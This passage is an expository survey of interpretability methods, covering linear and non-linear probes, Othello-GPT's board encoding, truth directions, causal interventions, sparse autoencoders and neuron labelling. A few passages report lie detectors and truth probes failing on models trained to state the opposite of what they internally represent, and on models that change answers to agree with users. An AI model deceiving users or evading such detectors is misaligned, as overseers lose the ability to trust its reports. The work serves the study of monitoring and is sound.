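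In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's vectors.

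Linear probes predicted the board poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, but stayed at about 25% on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on what the model had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

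Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and those of the opponent. In their tests, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones. They also changed the model's predicted moves by pushing its vectors along the directions found with the new labels, which suggests that the model uses those directions.

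A little algebra shows why the relabelling mattered so much. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = c · t, and so c = m · t.

The colour is the product of m and t. Even if the model's vectors contain both, no linear readout of the two can compute their product, for the same reason that none can compute "exactly one signature" from the two signatures. Over a whole game, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black half the time and white the other half.

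This also explains the poor scores. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and picked colours at random for the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white. The linear probes had probably learned little more than which squares were occupied.

With hindsight, the model's version is the natural one. The rules treat both players alike, so a network that predicts legal moves has to track which discs belong to the player about to move, not what colour they are. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A probe for distance would find a non-linear representation, even though the square is more convenient for Newton's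 law.

The Othello result shows that a single linear probe can miss a human concept that is only one simple step away from the network's own variable. To detect "black", researchers can fit one linear probe for Black's turns and another for White's. If a flexible probe succeeds, with proper controls, where a linear one fails, a similar step may exist.

A linear probe can be misleading if its labels come from only part of the range of cases. Suppose all the labelled boards had Black to move. On those boards, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs, so a probe for "black" would be almost perfect, even on held-out boards from the same source. But on White's turns it would classify nearly every black disc as white, because it had learned to detect "mine".

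Others have since repeated the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours", depending on the layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that they all learned the board layout, with very similar features.

### Concepts that a linear probe misses

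Lee and colleagues collected evidence for and against the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Gender, sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness all have linear representations in at least some models. But days of the week and months lie on a circle, and numbers used in addition lie on a spiral, so a single direction can't fully capture them.

Whether a linear probe works depends on the concept as much as on the shape of the representation. If the seven days of the week sit evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest. A linear probe can therefore decode "weekend" from the circle, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because those days are not neighbours.

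The survey also describes work by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map could turn a model's vector for a country into its vector for the capital, but no such map turned companies into their chief executives. Pairs that often appear together in the training text tended to have a linear relation, and rare pairs did not. Models may still store these rarer facts in some other way.

Agarwal tested probes for 17 concepts in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.90 AUROC on six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language. Scores for causation, contrast, hedging and negation stayed near chance with every probe, including those with an added hidden layer. Agarwal concludes that the models' representations, rather than the probes, limit these scores.

 

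That conclusion is probably too strong. For all six easy concepts, the negative examples came from different sources than the positive ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source. This was not possible for the four hardest concepts, whose negatives were all made by rewriting the same passage. Agarwal also condensed 300 to 500 tokens into one vector, which a single "because" may barely affect. The scores may therefore depend as much on the examples as on the concepts.

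*Steerable but Not Decodable* gives a rough idea of how often linear reading fails. In 61 of 72 combinations of model and task, the model's own output layer, which is linear, was enough to read the relevant information. Another needed a small correction to that method, and five needed a probe with a hidden layer. None of the methods tried worked for the last five, although the researchers could still use the vectors to steer the model. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), flexible probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions.

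Probes can also score well overall but fail to distinguish two of the concepts they cover. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* notes that its probes for 28 emotions do not directly test whether fear is separable from nervousness. Testing that directly requires a probe trained on only those two emotions.

### Whose concept is it?

Some philosophers doubt that a probe can find a network's concepts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, everything that falls under it, from its meaning. The user of a probe supplies examples from a small part of the extension, and many meanings fit those examples. Where people see an aeroplane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this to W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at examples never settles what a word refers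 to.

Räz also borrows Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list can be false if the true one is not on it. Räz applies the argument to methods that choose from a fixed set of concepts, but the Othello case shows that it also applies to probes. Li and colleagues' list was black, white and empty. Their flexible probes identified those states almost perfectly, yet the variable the model used was not on the list. The probes had found a real relation between the labels and the vectors, but inferring that the model used the concepts black and white would have been a mistake.

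More varied examples narrow the range of possible meanings, as Räz accepts, and checking the result with a different kind of method also narrows it. A labeller who plans to train a new readout can accept part of the objection, because the network only needs to make the concept easy to compute, not have it in any deep sense. But the readout still has to follow the intended meaning, and a limited set of examples doesn't guarantee that it will.

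### Which of the five claims a good probe supports

A probe that succeeds on held-out data and beats its baselines shows that the concept is decodable, and therefore expressible. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim makes sense only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and set of inputs.

How well a probe supports the claim that a concept can be learned from few labels depends on how many labels the probe needed. Agarwal's probes had 1,400 labelled passages per concept, which one person could label by hand with some effort. Nanda and colleagues' probes converged after about 100,000 training samples, which is too many to label by hand, though a computer can label them from the rules of Othello.

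A successful probe alone does not show that the network uses the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists drawing that conclusion among the improper uses of probing and recommends treating a successful probe as a hypothesis to check with causal tests. It also warns against concluding from a low score that a network does not encode a concept, since the probe may be too simple or the layer wrong.

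A probe also doesn't show that the concept it detects matches the human one on unusual inputs, because its test data usually comes from the same source as its training data. If every board in that source has Black to move, a probe for "black" can pass every test even if it actually detects the pieces of whichever player is about to move.

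## Checking that a probe has found the intended concept and that the network uses it

A probe that does well on held-out photographs from the tank parable may detect either tank type or brightness. To find out which, a researcher needs photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud and American tanks in sunshine. A probe for tank type still works on those pictures, while a probe for brightness gets nearly all of them wrong. To test whether the network also uses what the probe detects, the researcher changes the network's vectors and observes the effect on its output.

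Researchers have studied both problems in detail for one concept, the truth of a statement. A reliable probe for truth could reveal when a language model writes something it internally represents as false.

### A truth probe that detects something else

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, using simple statements such as those about which country a city is in. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough language models represent truth along a direction.

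Truth is likely to correlate with how probable the text is. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85. It was −0.63 for the negated versions, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model rates "France" as the most likely country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so probability alone could not explain how well the truth probes transferred.

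An earlier kind of probe, a small non-linear network, did poorly on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on several topics and tested them on scientific facts absent from the training set. At one layer of LLaMA 30B, the probes correctly classified 82% of the facts but only 37% of the negated ones. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 57%.

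Accuracy below 50% suggests that a probe has learned something that reverses under negation. Let a be +1 if the city and country in a statement belong together and −1 if not, and let n be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one with "not". Truth is then t = a · n:

| Statement | a | n | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
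| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the training statements are all ordinary, a and t are identical, just as "black" and "mine" were on Othello boards with Black to move. A perfect probe for a would predict t with an AUROC of 1 on ordinary statements and 0 on negated ones. Because t is the product of a and n, a linear probe for truth can succeed on both kinds of statement only at a layer where the network has already combined the two.

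### Consistency does not single out truth

Some researchers hoped to avoid labels, since people cannot always check whether a statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which answers each question with both "yes" and "no" and looks for a direction along which the two answers get opposite truth values. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two answers, training minimises

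(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, can meet these demands just as truth does. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, then setting p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero.

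The proof doesn't show which property training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance. Two other unsupervised methods separated the prompts by the random word, as did contrast-consistent search in many runs. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

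In both experiments, the distracting property was independent of the sentiment, so even a modest number of sentiment labels would have counted against it.

### Truth probes in newer models

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that whether a probe finds truth or a correlate can depend on the layer. They trained probes on ordinary statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. At layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, as it would be for a probe that had learned a correlate of truth and ignored the negation. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both ordinary and negated statements.

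This helps explain an earlier attempt to fix the negation failure. *Truth is Universal* used two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not, and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were equally important at layer 12, the layer *Truth is Universal* had examined. The reversing direction dominated earlier layers and faded in later ones. A researcher should therefore choose a layer by how well its probe transfers, because held-out accuracy alone cannot distinguish layer 4 from layer 20.

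In the same model, probes transferred widely between simple tasks but poorly to harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, including negated ones. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so their truth could be decoded, but along a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the drop. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains why probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) transferred well across logical rewordings but less well to demanding question-answering tests.

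When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies.

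The labels in the pretence test follow the instruction, not the facts, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score near 0 and one that tracked compliance would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. A labeller may intend "true" or "honest", which are different concepts, but ordinary statements do not distinguish them.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that training on a single domain had not found. They propose that models encode truth along many directions, some shared by all domains, some by a few and some specific to one. They also erased all linearly decodable information about one kind of truth. Consistent with their proposal, probes trained on the other kinds remained perfect on their own kind but transferred to only some of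 the remaining domains.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because most pairs of probes from different tasks pointed in quite different directions. Comparing angles can mislead, though. Suppose two probes both give a weight of 1 to the direction that carries truth, and each spreads weights with a total length of 3 over unrelated directions along which the vectors barely vary. The cosine between the probes is only 1/10, yet they score every input almost identically. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

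similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √( w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂ ),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It does not remove the need for labels, however, because computing it requires a probe trained on the new domain.

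Transfer can also fail when the model changes instead of the statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models that had learned through training to state the opposite of what they represented as true. Both probes performed much worse. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify what the models represented as true.

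### Three ways to test whether the network uses a concept

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. For example, a component that normally indicates that two pictures match is wrong when it takes its "match" value for pictures that differ, and the network's answer should then be wrong in the corresponding way. A probe tests only whether the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the vectors while the network is running.

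The simplest intervention is to erase a direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, replacing each representation φ with

φ′ = φ − (φ · u)u

removes everything that varied along it. If the network then does worse at the task, and worse than after erasing random directions, it was relying on something in what the researcher removed. If nothing changes, the network did not need that direction, but it may have the same information elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements across all their domains. Erasing one of them would leave the others intact.

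A second method is to shift the representation along a direction d, replacing φ with φ + αd, where α sets the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 13B statements about Spanish words and had it label them "TRUE" or "FALSE". They shifted the vectors for false statements towards "true" and measured

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where each D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. They also ran the experiment in reverse.

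| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe for truth | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| From the average false to the average true statement | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| From the average unlikely to the average likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Both truth directions came from the same statements about cities and their negations, and they classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But they had very different effects on the output, so how well a direction classifies statements can be a poor guide to how much it influences the model's answers. The direction from unlikely to likely text classified truth badly overall but changed the answers substantially, perhaps because truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in these Spanish statements. A successful shift therefore shows that the output is sensitive to a direction, but not which concept the direction represents.

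Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shifting along domain-specific directions raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by an average of 0.05, while shifting along the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction was therefore less useful for steering, even though it was the most widely decodable. However, both effects were small, and the questions resembled the data used to derive many of the domain-specific directions.

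The third method replaces part of one input's representation with the same part of another's. This tests a more detailed hypothesis, because it predicts a particular answer. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 and requires carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 gives 29 without a carry. If a network stores the carry in one place, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

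The carry is probably not stored in a single coordinate of the representation, so researchers first look for a map to new coordinates, one of which is the carry. They apply the map, swap that coordinate between two inputs and convert the results back to the original coordinates. They train the map so that these swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible, then test it on other pairs of inputs.

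### Why the map has to be simple

If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a successful swap means almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak conditions some map will match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- no two inputs produce the same representation at any layer;
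- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network has enough units to assign some to each part of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

If every input has its own representation, the map can identify the input from its representation. It can then compute what the algorithm would output for that input after the swap and return a representation that makes the network give the same output, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only produces the matching output.

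Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". Sutter, Minder and colleagues hypothesised a variable that records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps produced the predicted name every time, even in untrained networks with random weights. But the map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore as important for a map as for a probe.

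Linear maps gave a more believable result. On a model with 410 million parameters, their success roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task and came close to perfect only when training was complete. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, and even before it began.

### Linearity is an assumption too

Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, which the definition of an algorithm doesn't require. Geiger and colleagues review evidence for and against this assumption. Researchers using linear methods have located variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar in language models. A linear code is also plausible because later parts of a system can read it easily. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which researchers had found a non-linear representation of a variable that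 affected a pretrained large language model's output.

But most of those studies looked only for linear representations, so they could hardly have found any other kind. Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences do use a non-linear code, storing a symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, and no rotation separates them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of the results over training, but acknowledge that they cannot justify this formally. In some cases the linear map did better than the network, which suggests that even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

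Searching only for linear representations has little downside for a labeller who wants to train a linear readout, because that readout could not use any other kind. It is riskier for someone who relies on the network's existing behaviour, because the network may be using a nonlinear representation that the search could not detect.

### A carry that the network can do without

Even linear maps can connect two things that the network keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this with grammatical gender and number. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first, g, is +1 if the subject is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. The second, s, makes the verb plural if s is positive and singular if it is negative. The network never uses g, and s is −1 for every singular subject.

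We can also describe the same representation by g and z = s + g, since this change of coordinates is linear and invertible. A sentence about a man has g = −1 and z = −2, while one about a woman has g = 1 and z = 0. If we copy only z from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man, z becomes 0 and g stays at −1. Converting back gives s = z − g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if feminine subjects cause plural verbs, even though g, which is perfectly decodable, has no effect on the network's output.

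Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same pattern for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Using rotations alone, they could not find a carry variable that behaved as predicted under swaps, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map. Within the two dimensions the map used, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers erased both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after erasing random pairs.

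The carry could therefore be decoded from a part of the representation that the model hardly needed for addition. The model may still use the carry elsewhere, or other components may have compensated for the loss. But in a further test, the same kind of map could link the carry signal to shifts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the direction that changed the verb. Researchers can expose false matches that swaps alone would miss by also erasing the two directions and checking whether they line up.

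### Reading the results

| Check and outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| The probe stays accurate where the concept and a correlate disagree | The probe is not relying on that correlate for inputs of this kind. Other correlates remain possible. |
| The probe's AUROC falls to near 0 on such inputs | The probe follows the correlate. Another layer or more varied labels may help. |
| The AUROC falls to near 0.5 | The probe follows neither reliably. The concept may still be decodable along another direction. |
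| Erasing a direction harms performance more than erasing random ones | The network relies on something in that direction. |
| Erasing it changes nothing | The network does not need that direction, but may use the concept elsewhere. |
| Shifting along it changes the output as predicted | The output is sensitive to that direction, which may stand for a correlate. |
| Swaps through a linear map give the predicted answers on new inputs | The network may use the variable. Erasing the same part is a further test. |
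| Swaps succeed only through a very flexible map | Almost nothing, since the map may be doing the work. |

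## Examining a network's own units for human and non-human concepts

A linear probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. In the Othello case, researchers looked for black and white discs while the network tracked "mine" and "yours". Researchers can instead start from the network's own units, work out what each one responds to, and see how many match concepts people recognise. If most do, that would suggest that an intended concept, if it is also a familiar one, is in the network or easy to build from related concepts. Unfamiliar concepts would mean that a learner can fit the labels in ways nobody would think to check.

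### From neurons to features

The obvious units to examine are *neurons*, the individual coordinates of a hidden layer. A neuron's *activation* is its value for a given input. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate it most. Early results were discouraging. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding".

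The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A network that ignores negative readings gets all three right. When two concepts are present, both readings drop to 0.5, and when all three are present the vectors cancel. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which a small network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features occurred at once, it learned 30 and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it packed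 four into three neurons, or three into two.

If concepts are directions and not neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this in four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and store the vectors φ(x) from one layer.
2. Set up a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, each of length 1, with many more directions than φ has coordinates.
3. For each direction compute an activation zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · φ(x) + bⱼ), and rebuild the vector as φ̂(x) = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.
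4. Adjust all the e, b and d to minimise ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term in step 4 is the error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero, so that a few directions account for each input. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a *feature*. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

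### How a unit gets a name

A language model usually does the naming. It reads the inputs on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. Researchers then score the description by what it predicts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran several such tests on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model:

- Detection: a judge model reads the description and some passages, and says in which of them the neuron fires. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
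- Simulation: a model predicts the activation for each token from the description alone. Putting the predictions in place of a switched-off neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
- Synthesis: a model writes text intended to make the neuron fire. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A good average score needs a baseline, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that score well.

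A newer method describes a whole vector instead of one unit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a fluent description may still be unfaithful in its details.

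### Shared units and unstable lists

Some units recur across networks. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues compared eight image networks, including classifiers, self-supervised networks and image generators, and looked for neurons that responded to the same parts of the same pictures. They called the matches they found Rosetta neurons. In 2024, Lan and colleagues paired autoencoder features from different language models by how well their activations correlated on the same text. The paired features were arranged more similarly in the two models than randomly paired ones. Matching particular units gives finer evidence than an overall similarity score, but only about the units that have a match.

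The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features recurred across them. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those trained with the penalty in step 4. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up a representation, not an inventory of what the model truly uses.

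The features that fail to recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of what is needed to rebuild the vectors and to predict text. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and as a group they lie in subspaces that do recur. For example, suppose one autoencoder describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No feature in one pair closely matches any in the other, yet both pairs span the same plane. A linear readout can use any direction in that plane, regardless of which pair the autoencoder found.

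Larger dictionaries change the list again, because they split broad features into narrower ones. The penalty can also make a broad feature miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a network represents an ordinary dog as a and a greyhound as a + b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with the directions a and b needs two activations of 1 for a greyhound, giving a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a and (a + b)/√2 needs a single activation of √2, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct every vector exactly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty. The "dog" feature then fires on ordinary dogs but not on greyhounds. Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

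A probe on the original vectors avoids the problem, since a · φ(x) equals 1 for both kinds of dog. This may be one reason why probes have done better at detecting named concepts. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the difference between the average vectors of texts with and without a concept detected it better than autoencoder features did. The concepts in that test were the features' own automated names, so features were often poor detectors of what they were named after. This fits the finding of Kantamneni and colleagues that autoencoder features did not improve probes on average. A missing feature is weak evidence against a concept, because the concept may be a sum of several features, or an autoencoder trained from another random start might have had a feature for it.

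### Neurons with one main job

Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

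Better tools, newer models and a looser definition of a neuron's job each explain part of the change. Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on that definition. Counting weak activations broadens a neuron's job to include related material. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, so it looks like a mixture of concepts only when judged by its inputs alone.

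inneratom-ai (2026) pushed back in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss, a measure of prediction error, within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a clear job, nobody could read the full list of what the largest model computes for a single token. The post does not test the 90% estimate, but its author plans to do so in a labelling study.

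A readout usually uses vectors from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, rather than MLP activations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do and probably contains something like superposition. If that is right, the vectors a readout uses can have it too, even in a model whose neurons don't.

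### What a clear job says about a human concept

People can describe a neuron that has a clear function, but its boundary may not match that of a human concept, and the usual scores hardly test whether it does. In the detection test, most random passages have nothing to do with dogs, so the description "dogs" would score well for a neuron that fires on all dogs, one that ignores greyhounds, or one that includes wolves. Distinguishing these neurons would require negative examples closely related to dogs.

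Some neurons have functions that are easy to understand but match no human concept. Cammarata followed a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the grouping, though no human labeller would sort text this way. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise like this. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A labeller who used that neuron to detect Colorado would usually be right but could be wrong on text about tornadoes.

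In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text based on the neurons' descriptions and effects. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A suitable neuron is good evidence that the network has something close to the concept, but labels are still needed to correct the boundary of that concept.

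### Chess ideas that grandmasters did not have

Networks can also represent useful ideas that people lack. The best-documented case is AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program in which researchers had earlier found familiar human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that nobody had labelled. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, so they compared the line of play it selected with lines it rejected. They looked for a sparse vector whose inner product with the network's representation was higher along the selected line than along the rejected ones.

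Two filters followed. The first kept only vectors whose example positions could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the right move in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only vectors that could be reconstructed better from the representations of AlphaZero's own games than from those of human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

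Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The study had no control group, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players may therefore have learned something about AlphaZero's general style as well as the particular concepts, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

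One player seems to have learned to provoke a pawn move with the bishop before retreating it, which weakens the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The player found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. The grandmaster who studied another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not learn it. This player found the right move in one of the early puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

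Provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens are both old ideas. AlphaZero was new mostly in how it combined them and when it put them ahead of rules such as bringing the king to safety early. The second filter also measures novelty against AlphaZero's representation of human games, which is not quite the same as what people know. The results still show that a network can have useful concepts that even its best human users lack, and that people can learn some of them from a few examples.

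### The same output from different insides

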